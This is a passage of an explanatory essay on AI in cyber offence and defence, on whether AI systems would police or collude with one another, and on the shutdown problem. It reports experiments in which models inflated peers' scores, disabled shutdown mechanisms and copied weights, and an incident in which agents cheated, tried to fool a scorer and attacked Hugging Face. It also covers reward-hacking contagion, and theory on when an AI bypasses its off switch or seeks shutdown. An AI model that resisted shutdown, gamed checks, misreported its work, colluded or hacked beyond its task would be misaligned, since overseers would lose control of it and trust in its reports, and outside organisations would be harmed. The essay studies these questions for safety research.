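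Progress has been slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. According to a dashboard from Anthropic (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the security researcher Patrick Garrity counted even fewer fixes, 217, in the project's public ledger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, had received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws, and he had confirmed six as minor ones. Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting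 to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

Finding flaws now takes little effort, but checking and fixing them still takes people a lot of time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies working on their own code are faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A better AI may therefore help a defender little until it can also make repairs that people trust.

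Early access is also temporary, because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. By November, almost seven months into Glasswing, outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws in open-source software.

### How long do defenders have?

Once a company publishes a patch, attackers can study what it changed and look for computers that still lack it. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation of serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that another firm, Flashpoint, found a longer average, which fell from 745 days to 44 between 2018 and 2025.

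*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median of 272 days. The figures differ because they cover different flaws. Rapid7 looked at 43 flaws that attackers had newly exploited in one quarter. Heaton looked at 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue, and nearly half of them were confirmed as exploited only after more than a year. Attackers exploit some new flaws almost at once and keep finding uses for old ones, so defenders can't ignore either.

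Defenders are usually slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The data are from February 2026, so they don't show whether Glasswing has helped. Public bodies are particularly slow. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that they had fixed only 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 46.2% for consumer-goods companies. Public bodies often have old equipment, unclear responsibilities and services they can't easily switch off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that poorly funded organisations like these face stronger attackers but can't make use of AI defences.

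However, defenders don't need to fix everything at once. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws. Defenders can also limit the damage after a break-in. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes an attacker who used automated tools against PaperCut, a printer management program. The attacker reached the first real victim less than four hours after starting work and eventually broke into 395 organisations. But investigators found that the attacker had gained full administrative control at only 12 of them (3%).

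### Why defenders use AI more cautiously

An attacker's AI can try something, see at once whether it worked, and try again if it didn't. A defender's AI works on systems that people are using, so if it installs a bad patch or blocks the wrong connection, it may cause the shutdown it was supposed to prevent. For this reason, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defensive work also often lacks a clear sign of success, so a person has to weigh each risky action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical industries hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality.

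Experiments suggest that this disadvantage is not decisive. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between attackers' and defenders' success when they counted a defence as successful only if it also kept the service running. This doesn't prove the two sides were equal, but it is evidence against attackers having a large, automatic advantage.

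AI attackers also have weaknesses that defenders can exploit. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that 21 AI models fell for decoys such as fake passwords 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. The research came from Horizon3, a security company whose chief executive promotes decoys as a defence. In a separate test of ten leading models, all broke in easily, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems reliably.

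By September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Rapid7 found operational use of AI in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and people still chose the targets in the cases it could document. But in November the NCSC responded to a surge in criminals' use of automated attack tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, these tools mostly look for simple mistakes such as leaked or default passwords. AI models that reached real systems during security tests that summer, when Hugging Face was attacked, also mostly used basic methods. Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of these intrusions, but a lot of organisations still don't take them.

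### From software to superintelligence

Software is unusually easy to repair. A company can write a patch once and send it to millions of computers, and it can test new code for flaws before anyone uses it. If defenders always check their code with an AI as good as the attackers', there may eventually be few flaws left to find. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make software much safer in the long run, although it thinks the transition will be risky.

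Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that reaches everyone overnight. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, by the campaign group PauseAI, points out that a virus copies itself, while people have to produce and distribute vaccines. People can install better ventilation and early detection before they know which disease is coming, but that takes years of construction and public spending.

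Security flaws in physical infrastructure also take a long time to fix. BCS's *Securing the age of AI* notes that many industrial control systems are old and were designed without security in mind. In 2026 attackers reached refrigeration controllers at roughly 700 French supermarkets. Operators can't always shut down a power station or a hospital to update its equipment, so some of the flaws that AI finds there will remain unfixed for years.

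The attackers in the evidence so far are also much weaker than a superintelligent system would be. Most are people who use AI as a tool, have limited budgets and fear arrest. A more capable system might recognise a decoy, complete every stage of an attack, and hide until it was ready. It could also attack the field with the weakest defences, so the results from software are less reassuring, even if defenders eventually win there.

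A misaligned AI might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. PauseAI argues that this gives attackers the advantage, because we don't know what is coming or how to defend against it. But we can't tell from our ignorance alone which side a new technology would favour, and an aligned system of similar ability might foresee the same weapons. The outcome would then depend on how much the two systems differed in ability and how quickly people let the aligned one act.

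Some of the findings about software probably apply to a stronger opponent too. Discovering a weakness is faster than repairing it everywhere, and people who must approve repairs will be slow compared with any AI. Both problems are likely to get worse as attackers improve. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's analysis, Seth Herd estimates that defences of this kind would work against AGI but not against a system that could strategise and innovate at a truly superhuman level. He thinks they might give months or years of extra safety, which could be critical if people used the time to prevent anyone from building such a system.

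## Would AI systems police one another or side with one another?

LeCun's idea of AI police assumes that the AI on guard will treat a misbehaving AI as an opponent. Companies already rely on a similar assumption. Agents produce far more work than people can read, so other AI systems check much of it, and those checks are only useful if the checker reports the problems it notices.

### Reasons to stay apart and reasons to join up

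Two misaligned systems needn't want the same thing. If one wants to fill the future with paperclips and the other with staples, each loses whatever the other gains. A developer can try to prevent collusion by using another company's model as the monitor and rewarding it for reporting faults. A single informer can also ruin a conspiracy. If 100 agents know about a plot and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is only 0.6%.

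That number depends heavily on the assumption that the agents decide independently. A company's agents are often copies of one model with identical weights, so if one copy stays quiet, the others may well do the same. In the extreme case where they all decide alike, the chance that nobody reports is 95%, however many agents there are. Models from different companies are less similar, but they learn from much of the same text by similar methods. Systems with different goals may also share an interest in not being switched off, because none of them can pursue its goal once it is off.

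Developers have a commercial reason to train agents to cooperate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to reach goals together. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had jointly solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that this kind of training may teach models to comply with other agents' requests and copy their behaviour, even when those agents are misaligned. Training agents to distrust one another might avoid this, but would probably lose some of the benefit of cooperation.

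### Would a model let another model be shut down?

Computer scientists at two Californian universities, led by Dawn Song of Berkeley, tested this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, first published in spring 2026. They gave eight leading models routine office tasks at a fictional company. Doing each task properly would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent, the "peer". Nobody told the models to protect the peer.

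A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scenarios in detail. In one, the model marks 20 of the peer's answers. Company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below a threshold, and the peer's true score is below it. In another, the model has to move files off a server that the company is about to close, but only files updated in 2025 or later. The peer's weights date from 2024, so the company will delete them if the model follows the rule.

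The model gets its information about its peer from a memory file. According to the file, the two have played 47 rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The file also lists a trust score, which is 9.5 out of 10 for a "good" peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a "bad" one.

Models make mistakes and can mark generously, so the researchers also ran the marking tasks without mentioning any shutdown. They counted inflated scores as protection only to the extent that inflation was more common when the peer's survival was at stake. For the other behaviours, they mostly checked what the model had done, for example whether the peer's weights had reached the second server.

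All eight models protected their peers in some way. They gave false scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the peer's weights to another server, or followed the policy more faithfully when told that the company was watching. The rates varied a lot by model and task. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a good peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Models also protected bad peers, though much less often.

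An overseer can deal with an open refusal much more easily than with a false score. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a similar split among four models in a separate experiment. Some overrode the shutdown, some refused to take part, and some complied. A peer's presence also made some models resist their own shutdown more often.

### Solidarity, role-play or imitation?

Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The paper's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of "harm" learned in safety training, and a real preference for preserving other models. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes comments in which the researchers raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity".

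Others offer more mundane explanations. In *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that models learn from human data and that people are protective by default. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks "models are just doing weird things" and that researchers should try to understand them better. The original study doesn't depend on which explanation is right. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that the study defines peer-preservation purely by what models do and makes no claim about consciousness or social feeling.

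Some features of the experiments could have encouraged the behaviour. The fictional company is called OpenBrain, like the front-runner in *AI 2027*, so a model might have treated the task as a story about dangerous AI. The memory file describes a history of friendship between the model and the peer. In the version of the server task where the model only has to delete files, making a backup first could be ordinary caution, because the weights are a very large file and the default instructions don't indicate that the company no longer needs them.

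The follow-up therefore varies each of these things. It replaces OpenBrain with the model's real developer, the games with chat about weather and travel, and the peer with a model from another company. One version states that the company no longer needs the files, and another replaces the weights with a customer database. If models rescued the database as readily as the weights, that would suggest caution about data rather than concern for a peer. In another version, the model has room to save either its peer's weights or the files of a human partner with the same trust score, but not both. In some runs, models avoided the choice by moving other company files to make room for both.

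The researchers also reproduced the behaviour with Gemini CLI and OpenCode, tools that companies use to run real agents. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro disobeyed by making the peer's weights appear to qualify for the transfer and moving them, then told the user what it had done. It cited its "long-term cooperative relationship" with the peer. The setting was still artificial, and in 16 runs the agents noticed that the weights file was almost entirely zeros, although the researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

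An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found that models did not protect AI peers more strongly than they protected humans. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI systems side with one another, because a model that did so should favour an AI over a person. A general reluctance to harm a partner fits the result better. The rates of protection also changed with how much reasoning the models did, most of all for Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced the most striking number in the original study.

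For a company that wants an AI to judge other AIs, the reason the judge inflates scores matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the judge is reluctant to cause harm, telling it that the company will archive a retired model's weights might help. If the cause is a friendly history with the other model, the company can withhold that history. Until one of these remedies works, a judge that inflates scores lets dangerous systems through, whether it acts out of misplaced kindness or loyalty.

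It is unclear how much artificial demonstrations of misalignment reveal about real deployments, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gave them little weight. The report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overstepped to finish them or appear to finish them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. A month later, a much larger incident occurred on OpenAI's own computers.

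### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a test of hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents running in parallel. Each was supposed to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, because of faults the test's designers hadn't noticed. Some of these agents looked for another way to pass and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

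METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on.

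The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Much of their later work was research into fooling this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

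Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
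| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

By this count, most agents cooperated because they all had the same problem and a general way to cheat would help everyone. Loyalty was a less common motive. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed none that used the others' work without contributing. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn from the result. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed to the "sacrifice" after concluding that it had almost no chance anyway.

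The agents did very little to police one another. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but the investigators describe only one that refused to take part at all. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that thought of alerting people, and none of them did. Some decided it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

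Agents did occasionally restrain one another. One asked the board whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to some data. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had probably joined in the hacking itself. So these agents could enforce a rule among themselves, but a much narrower one than their developer wanted.

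The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a reason to be cautious about generalising from this incident. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the 1,200 were not a fair sample. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack took part in the attack, but tens of thousands of others never used the board. The incident is therefore better evidence of how agents already inclined to cheat behave together than of whether an honest agent would have reported them.

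The investigators themselves had to trust an AI to report on others. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change as models improve.

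### Does cheating spread, or do agents report it?

The July incident wasn't an experiment, so it can't show whether agents cheated because they had seen others do it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

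When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. On a new task with no earlier work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

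Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat that the trick exists. If this holds outside the laboratory, an AI police force would have to hide evidence of cheating from other agents as well as punish it.

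*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test with a quite different result. The researchers had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, solve 71 mathematical problems and share their proofs, and told them not to cheat. After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one found a weakness in the program that checked the proofs. Word of the weakness spread in about 27 minutes, and agents exploited it to "solve" the remaining 34.

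Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never found out about the trick. The whistleblowers examined suspicious proofs, warned other agents, filed bug reports and proposed repairs, all without being asked. Because the agents had identical weights, this split is strong evidence against the idea that copies of one model must take the same side.

Incentives probably explain much of the difference from July. In DeepMind's test, the first accepted proof closed a problem for everyone else, so each cheat took away honest agents' chance to solve it. In July, one agent's successful cheat would have helped the others. DeepMind's agents also had clear instructions and a channel for complaints, while the agents in July saw no easy way to reach a person.

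The whistleblowers still lost because they couldn't remove a false proof, block a cheat or reopen a problem, and nobody was watching the complaints channel in real time. In Mohseni's model, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty holds misaligned systems back, and here the penalty was zero even though detection was good.

Agents can also neither police nor side with one another. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. None of the runs copied or removed the cheat. This was one developer's informal test of one tool, so it hardly outweighs Vaid's experiments. Mawer's explanation, that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work and not through the code itself, fits both results.

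### Would rival AIs fight at all?

The agents in these cases mostly shared a developer. Two powerful systems built by rival countries might have opposed goals, but they still might not fight. Countries with opposed interests usually don't, and the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation in 1995. War wastes resources, so there is normally some division of what is at stake that both sides would prefer to fighting.

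Suppose systems A and B both want control of 100 data centres. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning them all, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 data centres in the fight. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 data centres, and B the rest, leaves neither worse off than a fight would. If they split them 60 to 40, each gets 10 more than it could expect from fighting.

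A deal can fail because each side has hidden information. If A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both of them 60. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Proving an advantage may also destroy it, since a system that reveals a secret way into its rival's computers gives the rival a chance to repair the flaw.

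Deals also fail when one side can't commit to keeping them. Suppose A is improving quickly and will have a 90% chance of winning a fight next year. By then, A could expect 80 from fighting and B nothing, so A could reopen the deal and leave B with at most 20. B can expect 30 from fighting today. Unless A can bind itself not to use its future strength, B does better to attack now, even though both would prefer a lasting 60–40 split. People facing an AI that grows stronger every month could be in B's position.

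The theory also explains Bengio's doubt about settling with a superintelligence. If A has a 99% chance of winning, B expects to lose 9 by fighting and would rather hand over everything, so they would avoid a war only through B's surrender.

AI systems might be better than governments at making deals. They could perhaps let each other inspect their code, or build a joint successor to enforce the terms. A deal would be good for people if the alternative were a war fought across their cities and power grids. But the 100 data centres belong to people, and A and B can agree to split them 60 to 40 and leave the owners with none.

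The owners could try to break up the deal by rewarding a system that reports it. If a joint takeover has a 30% chance of success and failure leaves both systems with nothing, A's expected gain is 18 data centres and B's is 12. The owners need only one informer, so they could offer B anything above 12. But B would have to believe that they would keep their promise and not simply switch it off after it reported. Rewards for reporting run into the same commitment problem, so a developer that wanted to use them would need a record of keeping its promises to AI systems.

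### Two settlements in *AI 2027*

Both endings of *AI 2027* include a deal between American and Chinese AI systems. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals. China's leading system is misaligned too. After both countries have built huge robot armies, the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty for their governments. Because neither side can credibly commit to the treaty, the AIs jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it, and both countries move to chips that can run only Consensus-1.

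The peace is real, but Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that created it, and that compromise leaves out human interests. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, rebuilds more carefully, and ends up with a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of officials and executives. China's system is again misaligned, but it is weaker because it has fewer chips. The American system offers it resources in distant space in return for cooperation, rather than destroying it as LeCun's police would. The Chinese government believes it has signed an ordinary treaty, but its own AI has betrayed it and later helps overthrow it. Elections follow, and people in both countries prosper.

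These stories are invented, so they aren't evidence of how likely either outcome is. They do show that whether AIs can reach an agreement determines very little about what happens to everyone else. Both deals hold and prevent a war, but people survive only in the second, because one of the negotiators answers to human beings and is strong enough to insist on terms that protect them. Even then, a misaligned system keeps a permanent share of the universe, and the committee that controls the stronger AI decides what everyone else gets.

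## Could an advanced AI decide to shut itself down?

In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 stops only because its developer catches it. People would be safer if a dangerous system switched itself off without anyone having to catch it first. Most researchers have instead studied whether an AI would at least let people switch it off, because a well-known argument suggests that it wouldn't.

### Why a system might want to keep running

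*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that has to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't otherwise care whether it exists.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the argument. For a wide range of goals and situations, a system is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running. Systems with those goals are therefore likely to try to keep running, and avoiding shutdown is one way to do so. The argument treats self-preservation only as a means to other goals and doesn't assume a built-in wish to live, so LeCun's point about evolution and drives doesn't answer it.

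Whether an AI would shut itself down depends on whether doing so helps its goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that gets a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where its reward is zero. If the agent understands its situation, it will shut down as soon as it can. That makes it fairly safe, but it won't do any work.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a formal argument that few goals are best achieved by shutting down. Suppose an agent can either enter one of two rooms, where it will have further choices, or shut down permanently. If we assign rewards at random, the best outcome is usually in one of the rooms, because they contain more possibilities. With ten equally promising outcomes, one of which is shutdown, shutdown would be the best only one time in ten.

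But developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad objects that models learn general lessons from training and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. A model could likewise learn that it should obey requests to stop.

Thorstad also points out that a system may have several goals. A system that values fetching coffee at 1 and respecting its owner's wishes at 5 will stop when its owner asks. The argument for self-preservation is therefore strongest for a system that cares about its task and little else, and nobody can yet rule out that training will produce such a system.

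### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a robot would leave its off switch enabled. In their game, the robot is considering an action that may help or harm its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the owner its plan and wait for the owner to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the owner, but it is uncertain what that is.

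Suppose the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. An owner who knows which case is real will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and the robot does best to wait. If the owner then switches it off, the action must have been bad, so the robot has lost nothing it cares about.

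Real owners sometimes choose wrongly. If they do so with probability *e*, the robot loses some of the good outcomes and suffers some of the bad ones, and waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 − 14*e*. With a 20% chance of error, waiting is still worth 3.2. Its value falls to zero when *e* is 3/7, or about 43%, and above that the robot does best to switch itself off without asking. So an AI could decide to shut itself down if it thought its own plan would do more harm than good and had almost no faith in its owner's judgement. But an owner who is wrong 43% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, and this robot would ask first if its owner were more reliable than that.

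A more confident robot is less willing to wait for its owner's permission. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, where *e* is the owner's chance of error. The robot therefore acts without permission once *e* is above 18%. If it is completely sure that the action is good, any chance of error is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where this is the right behaviour: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a misaligned AI that was sure of its values might see all of humanity as too unreliable to be allowed to switch it off.

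Developers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants is useless. The robot may also have ways to learn that don't depend on its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in that case it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that in practice AI systems will usually treat their goals as settled, in which case a person who intervenes is just an obstacle. The paper offers no proof of this and acknowledges rival views.

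The game also assumes that the owner knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI has code for deleting the owner's unwanted files, which suits either an old or a new version of the operating system. The AI knows which version the code suits, while the owner knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

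| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, an owner with the old version will refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and an owner with the new version will agree, because it would be worth +2. The average result over all four combinations is 1. If the AI instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. Both do better when the AI sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the AI shares the owner's goals and the owner is perfectly rational.

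In this example, the AI could tell the owner which code it has and then safely leave every decision to the owner. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the AI can pass on everything it has observed. If it can pass on only part, more communication sometimes makes it defer less. People overseeing a system much more capable than themselves would probably get only part of what it knew, because it couldn't explain everything in the time they had.

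### The shutdown problem

The off-switch game relies on the robot wanting what its owner wants. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a safeguard that would work even if developers fail to achieve this. Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues posed an earlier version in 2015.

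Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. The first shows that, under conditions that seem harmless, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second shows that agents that can tell good results from bad ones well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that the more an agent cares about the future, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. An agent that looked only a minute ahead wouldn't spend a week sabotaging its shutdown button to gain another year of work, but it also couldn't manage a long project.

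Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street and still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an AI that hears an urgent request to stop learns that carrying on may be disastrous, and if it cares about people's wishes, it has a second reason to obey. One of Thornley's conditions rules out this second reason by assuming that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the shutdown button, not about the interference itself.

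This is a fair criticism of any claim that the theorems alone predict resistance. But its defense of the off switch assumes that the AI already cares about people, and people need an off switch mainly because the AI might not.

Thorstad and Thornley also disagree about whether an AI should ever arrange its own shutdown. Thornley counts this as a failure. Thorstad doesn't require an AI to avoid it, because an AI whose actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage people to switch it off.

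### An AI that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley's proposed solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run until shutdown. For example, a POST agent that collects coins might prefer three coins to two in a ten-minute run, and eight to five in an hour-long run. But it has no preference between any ten-minute run and any hour-long run, however many coins it collects in each.

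Having no preference between the two runs is different from thinking they are equally good. If an agent considered three coins in ten minutes exactly as good as eight in an hour, a ninth coin would make it prefer the longer run, and it would have a reason to stop people from using its off switch. A POST agent still has no preference after the extra coin. *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice* explains that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything to make one length of run more likely than another. Thornley argues that it would get on with its work and leave the button alone, roughly as a person might who was certain that nothing could change their chance of dying at any moment.

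In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. tested the idea on simple agents that move around a small grid. They trained the agents with a reward that discourages always choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to choose between lengths at random and to pursue their goals well within each length. Because the agents and their environment were so simple, this is only initial evidence that the method could work for advanced systems.

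Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents can end up with fewer coins. In some of these grids, an agent can press a button to make the game last longer. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and gets 50.5 on average. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins.

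The objection is correct, but the off switch is meant to guard against an agent that extends its own running time whenever this would be productive. Developers could instead set the length of each run themselves and let the agent do its best within it. No one yet knows how much value they would lose this way in real work, and a company in a close race might not accept even a small loss.

A POST agent wouldn't shut itself down to protect anyone, since it doesn't prefer a shorter run to a longer one even if the longer run is a disaster. People have to notice the danger in time and decide whether to shut it down.

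### An AI that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. They argue that developers might be able to do this with reinforcement learning, and that it would avoid some of the dangers of self-preservation. The goal could also serve as a tripwire, because a system that became able to reach its off switch would use it, which would reveal that ability to its developers. Until then, developers could get useful work from the system by offering to shut it down in return for completing a task.

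*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the tripwire. The developers put the AI inside two nested sandboxes. They make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an AI with any ability that would worry them could escape the inner one. Between the two is a simple, reliable off switch. The AI's main goal is to shut itself down by pressing this switch. If it can't, its second goal is to be helpful.

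For example, developers who worry that the AI could get unrestricted access to the internet might set up a web page that shuts the AI down the first time it visits, and tell it the address. If they worry about manipulation, they can give the AI puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier to solve than manipulating a real person, and let the answers open the inner sandbox. An AI too weak to do any of this settles for being helpful. The AI's own goal leads it to trigger this kind of tripwire, whereas other tripwires have to catch a system that may be trying to hide.

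Conitzer gives an informal proof that, under several assumptions, developers who use the method will never build a dangerous AI. Suppose we could score ability on a single scale, where a model can escape the inner sandbox at 60 and becomes dangerous at 80. If each new model scores 10 points more than the last, one of them will land between 60 and 80. It will shut itself down, and the developers will stop there. But if a model that scores 55 is followed by one that scores 85, no model will shut itself down before the dangerous one is built. The method therefore works only if progress is gradual, as LeCun expects. It also requires that developers have thought of every dangerous ability, that the AI actually presses the button, and that people then stop building stronger models.

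The last assumption may be the weakest. A company whose best model has switched itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the model back on, especially in a close race. Each company may take bigger risks than the last. Conitzer also warns that people might come to depend on an AI for years before it worked out how to leave the inner sandbox.

### What could go wrong with a wish for shutdown?

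An AI that wants people to switch it off may behave badly to make them do it. If completing a project would get it shut down in a month, but threatening to poison a reservoir would get it shut down in a minute, the threat is the better plan. Soares and colleagues raised the problem of manipulation in 2015, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that their own proposal can overcome it. Conitzer's button helps because a capable system can shut down faster by pressing it than by frightening anyone. A system too weak to reach the button but strong enough to make a convincing threat would still be dangerous, so developers would have to set the inner sandbox very precisely.

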